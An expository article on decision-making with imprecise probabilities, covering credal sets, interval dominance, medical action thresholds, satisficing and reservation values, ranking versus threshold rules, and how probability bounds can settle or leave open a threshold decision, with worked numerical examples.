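# When probability bounds are enough to decide: ranking rules and threshold rules

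## Decisions, probabilities and bounds: the basic ideas

A decision under uncertainty is a choice among options whose results depend on something the decision-maker does not know. Decision theory, the study of such choices, usually works with exact probabilities, but decision-makers often know only a range. For example, a doctor may know that a new treatment helps somewhere between 60% and 80% of patients. If the older treatment helps 50% and the two are otherwise alike, the new one is better at every rate in the range, so learning the exact rate would not change the doctor's choice. If the older treatment helps 70%, the new one could be better or worse, and the range does not settle the choice. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied both situations since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly under the name of imprecise probability.

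### Alternatives, states and expected utility

A decision's alternatives are the options, and its states are the ways the world might turn out. In an example from Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory*, a traveller can take a bus or walk, and the traffic may be heavy or light. Each combination of alternative and state has a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the traveller. The bus is worth −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, while walking is worth −1 whatever the traffic.

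An alternative's expected utility is the average of its outcome values, each weighted by its probability. If heavy traffic has a probability of one half, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Walking has an expected utility of −1, so the traveller should take the bus. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the general advice as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

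The one half in this calculation is a point estimate, a single number given for an unknown probability. For many events, nobody can justify a point estimate. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) is the chance that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 will find it hard to explain why the answer is not 0.75001. Bounds make a weaker claim, that the unknown probability lies between a lower and an upper limit. A traveller who cannot justify one half may still be confident that the probability of heavy traffic lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

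A point estimate of a probability demands more knowledge than bounds that contain it. If a probability is 0.67, it follows that it lies between 0.34 and 0.97, but knowing that it lies in that range isn't enough to conclude that it is 0.67. Some critics object that bounds demand more knowledge because they take two numbers instead of one. Loui, Feldman and Kyburg (2013) call this objection silly in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, a 1986 paper that went online in 2013.

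When only bounds are known, many probability distributions fit them. A distribution gives every state a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The credal set is the set of all distributions that the available information allows. For the traveller, it contains every distribution that gives heavy traffic a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. Such sets also arise in other ways. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, which is about health-care decisions, Iskandar (2026) mentions two syntheses of the evidence that are both defensible but disagree.

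A credal set can hold more information than a list of intervals. Take an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probabilities of drawing blue and of drawing yellow each lie between 0 and 2/3, but these two intervals don't show that the probabilities add up to 2/3. A bet on "blue or yellow" therefore has an exactly known chance of winning, although a bet on either colour alone does not.

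Each distribution in the credal set gives an alternative its own expected utility. The smallest of these values is the alternative's lower expectation and the largest is its upper expectation. With p for a distribution, s for a state and u(a, s) for the utility of alternative a in that state:

lower expectation of a = minimum, over all p in the credal set, of Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

upper expectation of a = maximum, over all p in the credal set, of Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

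If heavy traffic has probability q, the bus has an expected utility of −2q + (1 − q), or 1 − 3q. Its lower expectation is −0.8, at q = 0.6, and its upper expectation is 0.1, at q = 0.3. Walking has an expected utility of −1 whatever the value of q, so the traveller should take the bus and doesn't need a point estimate to know this. With more states, the arithmetic takes longer but the principle is the same. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, finds both expectations by linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a weighted sum within a set of limits.

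### Two rules and a line

A ranking rule orders the alternatives by probability of success or expected utility and takes the top one or few, as the doctor does when choosing between two treatments. A threshold rule accepts any alternative whose probability or expected utility reaches a set level, as a lender does when approving every loan with at least a 95% chance of repayment.

Both rules depend only on whether a quantity is above or below a fixed value, not on how far it is from that value. A threshold rule compares a probability or expected utility with a set level. A ranking rule compares the difference between two alternatives' scores with zero. For example, a bookmaker needs a specific number to post odds on a race, but a customer who can only take or refuse those odds just needs to know whether the probability is high enough to take them.

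A decision is settled when every distribution in the credal set gives the same answer. Iskandar similarly separates conclusions that hold under every admissible distribution from those that depend on which distribution the analyst happened to choose.

Loui and colleagues illustrate the point with a bet on a coin at even odds. Suppose a player stakes one unit, wins one unit on heads and loses the stake on tails. If heads has probability p, the expected gain is 2p − 1, and refusing the bet gives 0, so betting has the higher expected gain when p is above 0.5. Decision theorists call 0.5 the action threshold here, the probability at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility.

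| Bounds on heads | Width | Expected gain per unit staked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Settled: take the bet |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.50 | −0.4 to 0.6 | Open |
| 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Open |

The narrowest bounds in the table give no answer because they lie across the line. Whether bounds give an answer depends on where they sit relative to the line, which their width alone does not show. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1950) considered a coin that somebody has just spun, and preferred to judge that the probabilities of heads and tails differ by less than 1/1000. That puts the probability of heads between 0.4995 and 0.5005, and even with bounds this narrow, a player cannot tell which side of an even bet to take.

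Very wide bounds can still be enough to decide. Pittarelli describes a choice in which one alternative has an expected utility between 2.4 and 56 and the other between −3.2 and 1.5. The first is better because its lowest possible expected utility exceeds the other's highest, a relation known as interval dominance. A narrower interval is less likely to contain any particular threshold, but narrowing it may not be worth the effort. If the probability of heads is between 0.49 and 0.52, for example, the wrong choice costs at most 0.04 of the stake in expectation.

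An open decision differs from a tie. Loui and colleagues point out that equal exact expected utilities are supposed to reflect indifference, while overlapping intervals often reflect ignorance. For example, if heads has a probability of exactly 0.5, taking the bet and refusing it are equally good, so a bonus of 0.01 for taking it makes taking it better. If the probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the same bonus moves the expected gain to between −0.39 and 0.61, and the decision is still open.

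With more than two alternatives there can be more than one line. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, together with six possible bets. Only three of the six are ever the best choice:

- a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, when heads has a probability below 2/5
- a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, when the probability is between 2/5 and 2/3
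- a bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, when it is above 2/3

Analysts who used point estimates of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.68 would recommend three different bets, and the information would support all three equally well. Troffaes concludes that maximising expected utility under an arbitrarily chosen probability is not robust. Bounds of 0.45 to 0.60 would remove the problem. They are still 0.15 apart, but both of the probabilities at which the best bet changes lie outside them, so the bet that pays 3 or 2 is best throughout that range.

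### What the bounds rest on

Everything so far takes the bounds as given. They can be limits that follow logically from what is known, confidence limits calculated from data, or ranges that a person states as a judgement. When the bounds settle a decision, the guarantee behind it depends on which kind they are.

Pittarelli gives an example of logical limits. An object drawn at random from a container has a probability of 0.7 of being black and 0.6 of being spherical, and nobody knows how colour and shape are related. The probability of a black sphere is at least 0.3, because 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3 and the excess over 1 has to be overlap. It is at most 0.6, because black spheres cannot outnumber spheres. An analyst who assumed that colour and shape are independent would get a point estimate of 0.42, but nothing in the information supports that assumption. The limits need no such assumption.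 If the two starting figures are correct, the probability must lie within the limits, and no later discovery about the container's contents can overturn a decision that the limits settle.

Logical limits can also be used before they are as tight as possible. *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (2013) discusses a deduction system by Frisch and Haddawy that narrows a probability interval step by step. Whenever the user stops it, the current interval still contains the narrowest one the system could compute from all the premises.

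Data from a sample give a weaker assurance, because confidence limits come from a procedure that is only guaranteed to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%. In an example from Loui and colleagues, an agent finds a berry and has to decide whether to eat it. Eating a good berry is worth 10 and eating a bad one −30. Leaving the berry is worth −10 if the agent later gets hungry and 0 if not. The agent has eaten four berries before, all good, and has gone hungry on 3 of 14 outings without food. At 99% confidence, the probability that the berry is good lies between 0.35 and 1 and the probability of hunger between 0 and 0.55, and these limits don't settle the choice. At 75% confidence, the limits narrow to between 0.75 and 1 for a good berry and between 0.15 and 0.30 for hunger. The expected utility is then between 0 and 10 for eating the berry and between −3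 and −1.5 for leaving it, so the agent should eat it.

The agent learnt nothing about berries between the two calculations. The second calculation settled the decision because the agent accepted a greater risk of error. Each pair of limits can now miss the true probability up to one time in four, and the argument for eating is secure only if both pairs hold. Any decision settled by confidence limits depends on those limits holding, so the confidence level should be reported with the decision.

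A probability range that somebody states as a judgement has a failure rate only if there is a record of that person's earlier judgements to estimate it from. Loui and colleagues imagine an expert who first gives a probability as 0.3 to 0.7 and then, with some coaxing, as 0.35 to 0.65. If the decision threshold were 0.33, the coaxing would settle the decision, because the whole range would then lie above the threshold, but it is hard to see how the decision would be any safer. A settled decision here means that anyone who accepts the stated range should choose the same way. Someone with a different range may choose differently without making a mistake in reasoning.

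Good proposed a way to make such judgements less arbitrary, which he called the device of imaginary results. For example, a person can put bounds on their probability that a man is telepathic by imagining that he guesses random digits correctly. If 20 correct guesses would make them think telepathy more likely than not, then Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, implies that their starting probability was above about 10⁻²⁰. If three correct guesses would still leave telepathy less likely than not, their starting probability was below about 10⁻³. This range is enormous, but it is enough for any decision that depends only on whether the probability is above one in a hundred.

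Philosophers disagree about what a stated range describes. Some think the person has an exact degree of belief but cannot identify it precisely, while others think there is no exact degree. When a decision is settled, the same alternative is best under every distribution in the set, so both views lead to the same choice. The dispute affects what to do when the best alternative depends on the distribution.

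### Origins of the idea

Good's 1950 book accepted probability judgements such as "between one half and three quarters" as inputs, and required only that ratios of utilities lie in some interval. Peter Fishburn's *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* (1965) examined how inequalities and bounds on the probabilities of states can fully or partially order strategies by expected utility. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that rational people should often regard more than one probability function as permissible, and that the set of permissible functions, called the credal set, should represent their beliefs. The philosopher Henry Kyburg preferred intervals because they can rest on objective knowledge of distributions, as he explains in *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013). He was apparently also the first to introduce interval dominance, according to *Normal form backward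 induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011). Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* combined earlier results into a general theory of statistics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* credits the book's influence for much of the popularity of the term "imprecise probability".

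## How the two rules work and when they agree

A threshold rule needs a level, and in many decisions the utilities determine it. The best-known derivation comes from medicine. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient for it, when no further test is available. This probability, called the action threshold for treatment, depends only on how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and how much it harms a patient who does not.

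### Deriving the action threshold

The doctor has two alternatives and the patient is in one of two states, so there are four outcomes to value. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, number their utilities like this:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

If p is the probability of disease, the two expected utilities are:

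treating = p · U1 + (1 − p) · U2

not treating = p · U3 + (1 − p) · U4

The benefit of treatment, B, is the difference it makes to a patient with the disease, U1 − U3. The harm, H, is what it costs a patient without the disease, U4 − U2. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

treating − not treating = p · B − (1 − p) · H

Treatment is better when this difference is positive, which means that p · B is greater than (1 − p) · H. Adding p · H to both sides turns this into p · (B + H) > H, so the doctor should treat when:

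p > H / (B + H)

With B = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is 0.1. Out of 100 patients who each have a 10% probability of disease, about 10 are ill and gain 9 each, while 90 are healthy and lose 1 each. The total gain and the total loss are both 90. At a probability of 20%, the gain would be 180 and the loss 80.

Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi's *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* lists as one of the model's assumptions that treatment exposes sick patients to the same side effects as healthy ones. U1 already allows for those side effects, so B is net of them, and an analyst who subtracts them again will set the threshold too high.

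The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so a benefit of 90 and a harm of 10 give the same threshold as 9 and 1. A doctor can therefore also work backwards from the probability. If the probability of disease is 0.2, treatment is right whenever its benefit is more than four times its harm. Judging whether a ratio exceeds four is often easier than putting a number on each quantity. According to Gouvernet and colleagues, the 1975 paper already held that doctors could use the model without exact values for the benefit, the cost or the probability.

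The same formula explains why the lender in the previous section approves loans with at least a 95% chance of repayment. Suppose the lender hands over 95 and is owed 100. The lender gains 5 if the loan is repaid and loses 95 if the borrower defaults, so the threshold is 95 / (5 + 95) = 0.95.

The derivation assumes that the four utilities stay the same whatever the value of p. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that doctors often apply the model where this fails. Their main example is a patient who has already had a blood clot in a vein. Anticoagulant drugs make another clot less likely but can cause serious bleeding. If the doctor treats the next clot both as the disease with probability p and as the bad outcome that lowers the patient's utility, the clot counts twice. They avoid this by taking the underlying condition as certain and putting the threshold on the risk of another clot without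 treatment:

risk threshold = risk of harm from treatment / share of clots that treatment prevents

Suppose the drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, prevents 80% of clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot. Treating 1,000 patients causes 20 bleeds. It prevents 20 clots if 25 of the patients would otherwise have had one, so the threshold is a 2.5% risk of a clot. A patient who minds bleeding twice as much as a clot has a threshold of 5%. The corrected threshold is never higher than the one from the original model, and Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why doctors' actual decisions have looked so different from those the model implies. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows that when a test is available, there are two thresholds instead of one, and testing is the best choice when the risk falls between them.

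### Ranking two alternatives

Pauker and Kassirer's calculation ranks two alternatives by expected utility, and this ranking reduces to a test on one probability. The same reduction works for any two alternatives and two states, provided that each alternative is better in one of the states. If one alternative is better in both, it ranks first whatever the probability, so there is no threshold.

For the traveller in the previous section, walking is better than the bus by 1 in heavy traffic and worse by 2 in light traffic. The threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), so the traveller should walk only if the probability of heavy traffic is above 2/3. The bounds of 0.3 and 0.6 are both below 2/3, so they were enough to choose the bus.

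Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, applies the argument to a patient whose sore throat may be a streptococcal infection or just an irritation. The doctor can prescribe an antibiotic at once or advise rest until the throat culture results arrive. Again, the doctor needs to know only whether the probability of infection is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. Manski points out that a court choosing between a guilty and a not-guilty verdict faces a problem of the same form.

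The threshold is even simpler when the more aggressive alternative has the same value in both states. Manski's example is surgery that always removes a tumour, whether or not it is malignant. Suppose a healthy patient without surgery has a utility of 1, an untreated cancer patient has a utility of 0, and surgery gives either patient a utility of 0.7. The surgeon should then operate when the probability of cancer is above 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is the utility a healthy patient loses by having surgery.

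With more than two states, a single probability can't describe the uncertainty, so the test must use the difference between the two expected utilities.

### Taking the top few

A ranking of many alternatives can also be equivalent to a threshold rule. Suppose a foundation can afford three of six equally expensive proposals, whose expected benefits are 9, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2. Taking the top three selects the proposals with expected benefits of 9, 8 and 7, and so does accepting every proposal with an expected benefit above 5.

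The cut-off of 5 is the value of the best proposal the foundation has to turn down, so a proposal deserves a grant if it is worth more than the one it would displace. Economists would call the cut-off the opportunity cost of a grant, since the money for any of the three winners could have paid for the rejected proposal instead.

The cut-off depends on the budget and the competing proposals. If the foundation could afford four grants, the cut-off would fall to 4. If a seventh proposal worth 10 arrived, the cut-off would rise to 7, and the proposal worth 7 would lose its place. A foundation that kept the old cut-off of 5 would then accept four proposals when it could afford only three. Ties can also prevent the two rules from agreeing, because if two proposals share third place, no cut-off selects exactly three.

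A practical advantage of a fixed cut-off is that a reviewer can apply it to one proposal without seeing the others. If proposals arrive throughout the year, the foundation can't rank them all before answering the first applicant, but it can use a cut-off estimated from earlier years.

When costs differ, the foundation needs to compare benefits per unit of money. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* recommends ranking health programmes by the ratio of net costs to net health benefits, with priority for those that cost least per unit of benefit. It also adjusts life expectancy for quality of life. Ranking by such a ratio works well when programmes are small relative to the budget or can be scaled up and down. It can fail when they are large and indivisible. With a budget of 10, a project that costs 6 and yields 12 has a better ratio than two projects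 that cost 5 and yield 9 each. But funding it first leaves only 4, which is too little for either of the others, so the total yield is 12 instead of the 18 that the other two would have produced together.

### Aspiration levels and reservation values

People selling a house or looking for a job usually can't compare all their alternatives, because most of the offers haven't arrived yet. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described a threshold rule for such cases. The seller sets an acceptable price, such as $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this price an "aspiration level", a term from psychology. He called the method satisficing, as he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978).

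Satisficing can save an enormous amount of work. Simon tried a version of it on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he could reduce the lines of play to fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one.

In Simon's account the aspiration level comes from experience. It rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A searcher who knows the cost of searching and the distribution of offers can do better and calculate the level. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, shows that the best policy for a job-seeker in this position is to accept any offer above a single critical value, usually called the reservation value, and to reject everything below it. If each new offer costs c, x is the next offer and r is the reservation value, then r solves:

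c = expected value of max(x − r, 0)

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the next offer would improve on r, counting an offer below r as no improvement. The job-seeker should keep searching until that average gain is less than the cost of another offer.

For example, suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 and each costs 2 to obtain. The expected gain from one more offer is then (100 − r)² / 200, which equals 2 when r = 80. The table compares this level with others.

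| Lowest offer accepted | Average number of offers | Average offer accepted | Average search cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 6.7 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 40 | 57.5 |

A level that is roughly right does nearly as well as the best one. Aiming 10 too low loses 1.7, and aiming 10 too high loses 5. Aiming far too high loses a lot. McCall similarly argues that job-seekers who overestimate the wages they can command stay unemployed for too long. If each offer cost 8 instead of 2, the best level would drop to 60.

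The best level in the table, 80, equals the net result it produces because the job-seeker is choosing between the offer in hand and further search, which is worth 80 on average. Simon found the same relation for the house seller in an appendix to his 1955 paper, where the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the house doesn't sell that day. A reservation value is therefore a threshold between two alternatives, like the doctor's, except that one alternative is to keep looking.

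When the places to search differ, the best policy combines both rules. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a research department that can develop one or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and would save 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and would save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha takes one period to develop, omega takes two, and the interest rate is 10% per period. Developed alone, alpha has an expected net present value of 55.5 and omega 19.7.

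The department should still develop omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. If omega succeeds, the department has its 240 and can skip alpha, and if omega fails, it can still develop alpha. Weitzman gives each technology a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave the department indifferent between keeping it and developing the technology. The reservation price is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. The optimal policy is to examine the alternatives in descending order of reservation price and stop when the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every unexamined alternative.

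Each reservation price depends only on the alternative's own rewards, cost and duration, so adding a third technology would leave the first two prices unchanged. Economists and computer scientists call this search task Pandora's box problem, after Weitzman's name for it. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) surveys its variants. Weitzman warned that the rule does not extend easily, since it assumes, for instance, that the rewards are independent, so a failure with one technology is no reason to expect less of the other.

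### The objection to satisficing

A house seller who would accept $15,000 finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory but, if sensible, prefers $25,000. A rule that treats the two prices alike therefore seems able to recommend a price the seller knows is worse. Simon raised this objection himself and gave two answers. First, offers for a house often come one after another, so a seller who accepts $16,000 has usually not turned down $25,000. If several offers arrive on the same day, Simon's seller takes the highest. Second, dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory can be a fair approximation when money above the aspiration level adds little to the seller's utility.

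Neither answer justifies taking $16,000 if someone has both offers in hand, cares about the difference and can compare them without effort or expense. Satisficing is justified only when finding alternatives or working out how good they are takes effort or money.

The effort of working things out can matter even when every alternative is already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires this person to act on everything that follows logically from what they know, which includes the digit. But computing the digit would be wasteful if doing so cost more than the prize.

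Some economists reply that a person who weighs these costs is still maximising, only with the costs included. George Stigler made this argument in 1961 with a model in which a second-hand car buyer searches until the cost of another visit equals its expected return. Simon accepted that the two descriptions could be mathematically equivalent, and had shown this for house sales in 1956. But he objected that the calculation requires estimating the costs and returns of search in a situation already too complicated to optimise. His house seller needs almost complete information about future offers to compute the best acceptance price. A seller without it can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. Savage suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

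The two sides are partly talking about different situations. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of research and finds two largely separate literatures. When the alternatives, outcomes and probabilities are known and the best choice can be computed, satisficing typically does worse than optimising. When nobody can determine the best choice, because the problem is too large or some outcomes can't be foreseen, satisficing can do better than more complex methods. Chess belongs to the second group. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) reports that a satisficing model fitted hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced players where models of maximisation failed. This result describes how good players choose, but it doesn't rule out a better method.

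### When several alternatives pass, or none

A ranking rule always produces a best alternative or a tie for best, while a threshold rule may accept several alternatives or none. A lender with enough money can approve every applicant who passes the threshold, but a doctor with three acceptable treatments still has to choose if the patient can take only one.

Simon's solution was to take the first satisfactory alternative found. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another. The choice then depends on the order in which the player examines the moves, which doesn't matter when one checkmate is as good as another. The doctor's three treatments may differ a good deal, so ranking the ones that pass is worthwhile if comparing them takes little effort.

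Suppose that no applicant reaches the lender's threshold and the best has an 80% chance of repaying. A lender who ranks the applicants and takes the top one will make this loan, with an expected result of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 95 = −15. A lender who uses the threshold will keep the money. The two rules disagree only because the first lender didn't include "lend to nobody" in the ranking. If the lender includes that option, with a value of 0, it ranks above the loan and ranking gives the right answer too.

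Sometimes doing nothing is impossible or is the worst alternative. A patient who will die without treatment should get the most promising one available, even if none reaches the success rate that doctors normally want. A threshold rule gives no guidance here unless someone lowers the threshold. Simon's satisficer would either lower it or look for new alternatives. Simon noticed that people like to look for new alternatives. When he gave students and friends a problem that included a gamble between very large profit and ruin, they were extremely reluctant to keep to the choices on offer and tried to invent safer ones.

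### Ranking by probability and by expected utility

Ranking by probability can contradict ranking by expected utility. Suppose alternative A gives a utility of 5 for certain, while B gives 6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. B beats A 60% of the time, so a person who wants the alternative most likely to turn out better should choose B. But B's expected utility is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is lower than A's 5.

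The two rules conflict here because the probability of winning doesn't measure the size of the win. B beats A by 1 if it wins and falls short by 5 if it loses. By the formula for the action threshold, B has the higher expected utility only if the probability of getting 6 is above 5 / (1 + 5), or about 0.83. Ranking by the chance of a better result favors B whenever that probability is above 0.5. The two rules therefore favor different options when the probability is between 0.5 and about 0.83.

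The two rules always agree when every alternative can end only in success or failure, and the value of each outcome doesn't depend on which alternative produced it. Expected utility then increases with the probability of success. This is why the doctor in the previous section could compare two treatments by their success rates, as long as the treatments were otherwise alike. If one had worse side effects, the success rates alone would not be enough.

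Comparing alternatives by which is more likely to win can fail to produce a ranking. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. All three have an average prize of 5. If the draws are independent, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Someone who always prefers the likelier winner therefore has circular preferences. These violate transitivity, one of the conditions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory in 1944.

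With three or more alternatives, a decision-maker can avoid the circle by choosing the one most likely to be the best. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making*, defend this as a reasonable rule for some people. They imagine eight students who could each take one of three classes, and list the score each student would get in each class.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
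|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| Share of students for whom it is the best class | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |

Class A has the highest average, but it is the best class for only one student, who would score 100 there, 5 in class B and 0 in class C. Class B is the best for four of the eight students. Kawakami and Tian add a third method, which finds the most common complete order of the three classes and selects the first class in it. Three students do best in C, then B, then A, and no other order is as common, so this method selects class C.

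Which class to recommend depends on how the student values the scores. If every point counts equally, class A is right for a student who could be any of the eight, because the one large gain outweighs the many small losses. If the student only cares about having picked the best class, B is right. Expected utility can also represent that preference by assigning a utility of 1 to the best class and 0 to the others.

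The probability of being best is also harder to estimate than an average. A school can estimate the average score in each class by assigning students at random, but it never sees the same student take all three. Kawakami and Tian can only derive bounds on that probability unless they assume something about how a student's scores in different classes are related.

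## How bounds settle a threshold test

A threshold rule either accepts or rejects when the probability is known exactly, but bounds can also leave the case undecided. Suppose the lender who approves loans with at least a 95% chance of repayment can only place each applicant's chance within a range.

| Chance of repayment | Result |
|---|---|
| 96% to 99% | Accept |
| 80% to 93% | Reject |
| 90% to 98% | Undecided |

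If the probability lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and the threshold is t, the rule is:

accept if L ≥ t

reject if U < t

undecided if L < t ≤ U

To accept an option, a decision-maker needs only one of the two bounds. An applicant whose chance of repayment is at least 96% passes, whether the upper bound is 97% or 100%. When the threshold is a maximum acceptable risk, the upper bound matters instead. For example, an airline that tolerates a 1% chance of losing a bag needs to know only that the chance is no higher than 1%.

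Some evidence gives only a lower or an upper limit, which rules out one of the three results. If the lender knows only that the chance of repayment is at least 90%, the true chance could be 91% or 99%, so the lender can neither accept nor reject. Raising the lower limit could justify accepting the applicant, but no lower limit could justify rejecting them.

### Why the endpoints are enough

The treatment in the previous section, with a benefit of 9 and a harm of 1, has an advantage over no treatment of 10p − 1, where p is the probability of disease. This is a straight line in p, so its lowest and highest values over any interval are at the ends. If p lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the advantage lies between 1 and 4, and the doctor can be sure that it is positive without checking any probability in between.

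If the advantage is positive at one end of the bounds and negative at the other, the bounds don't settle the decision. Manski's surgeon, whose threshold is a 0.3 probability of cancer, cannot tell what to do knowing only that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.5.

With more than two states, if limits on weighted sums of the probabilities define the credal set, the highest and lowest expected utilities occur at its corners, so an analyst only has to check the corners.

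Checking only the ends of the range can mislead when the quantity being tested isn't linear in the unknown probability. Suppose a workshop has two machines that break down independently, each with the same unknown probability q each day. The probability that exactly one breaks down is 2q(1 − q). If q lies between 0.1 and 0.9, this is 0.18 at both ends but 0.5 in the middle. A manager who checked only the ends would wrongly conclude that the probability must be below 0.3. The same problem can arise when utilities change with the probability, as Djulbegovic and colleagues warn they sometimes do in medicine. In such cases, the analyst has to find the lowest and highest values across the whole range.

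### When the threshold is uncertain too

A doctor may be unsure of the threshold as well as the probability. Suppose the doctor judges the benefit of treatment to be between 4 and 19 times its harm. The threshold is then between 1/20 and 1/5, or 0.05 and 0.2. If the probability of disease lies between 0.25 and 0.6, the doctor should treat, because even the lowest possible probability is above the highest possible threshold. If the probability lies between 0.01 and 0.04, the doctor should not treat.

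If the probability lies between 0.10 and 0.15, the decision is open even though the range is narrow. Learning the exact probability would not settle it, because every value in that range falls between the two possible thresholds. Learning about the benefit and harm would help more. If the benefit turned out to be at least ten times the harm, the threshold would be at most 1/11, and the doctor should treat.

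Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) also use a range of reasonable thresholds in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. Their main example is men whose blood test points to possible prostate cancer. They consider it unreasonable to require a risk of high-grade cancer above 20% before accepting a biopsy, so a man whose risk is certainly above 20% should have one, whatever his exact threshold within that range.

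A range of thresholds can also be enough to choose a method of diagnosis. In one hypothetical study, using a prediction model was better than using a simpler test, biopsying everyone, or biopsying no one, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. A doctor who can say only that a patient's threshold is between 5% and 20% can still choose the model.

Thresholds are often uncertain because nobody knows exactly how well a treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents some heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, the threshold is a 10% risk of a heart attack. If it prevents 20%, the threshold is 5%. A doctor who doesn't know which figure is right can still recommend the drug to a patient whose risk is between 12% and 30%.

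A published threshold can look more exact than it is. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* (Yu, Vollenweider and colleagues, 2013) found 20 guidelines that linked treatment for a chronic disease to a calculated risk, such as a 20% risk of heart disease within ten years. Only one had weighed benefits against harms quantitatively. The paper also mentions a proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward to use two thresholds with an undecided zone between them.

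When two quantities depend on the same uncertain value, comparing their ranges separately can leave a decision open unnecessarily. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* defines a treatment's benefit to an ill patient as the health gained, converted into money, minus the treatment's cost. The harm to a healthy patient is the health lost, converted at the same rate, plus the cost. Suppose the treatment costs $1,000, an ill patient gains half a year of healthy life, and a healthy patient loses 0.02 of a year. If a healthy year is worth between $20,000 and $50,000, the benefit is between $9,000 and $24,000 and the harm is between $1,400 and $2,000.

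The threshold is between 0.077 and 0.135 when harm and benefit are calculated using the same value for a healthy year. A patient whose probability of disease is at least 0.15 should therefore have the treatment. Using separate ranges for harm and benefit would leave the choice undecided, because the greatest harm and the smallest benefit together give a threshold of 0.18. That combination is impossible, because the greatest harm requires a healthy year to be worth $50,000 and the smallest benefit requires it to be worth $20,000.

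### Bounds from a mean and a standard deviation

Very crude information can be enough to bound a probability on one side. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) begins with a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and has a known mean m. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it reaches a level a above m is at most m/a. For example, a server that runs at 10% of its capacity on average can run at 50% or more for at most 20% of the time. Otherwise, the busy periods alone would push the average above 10%.

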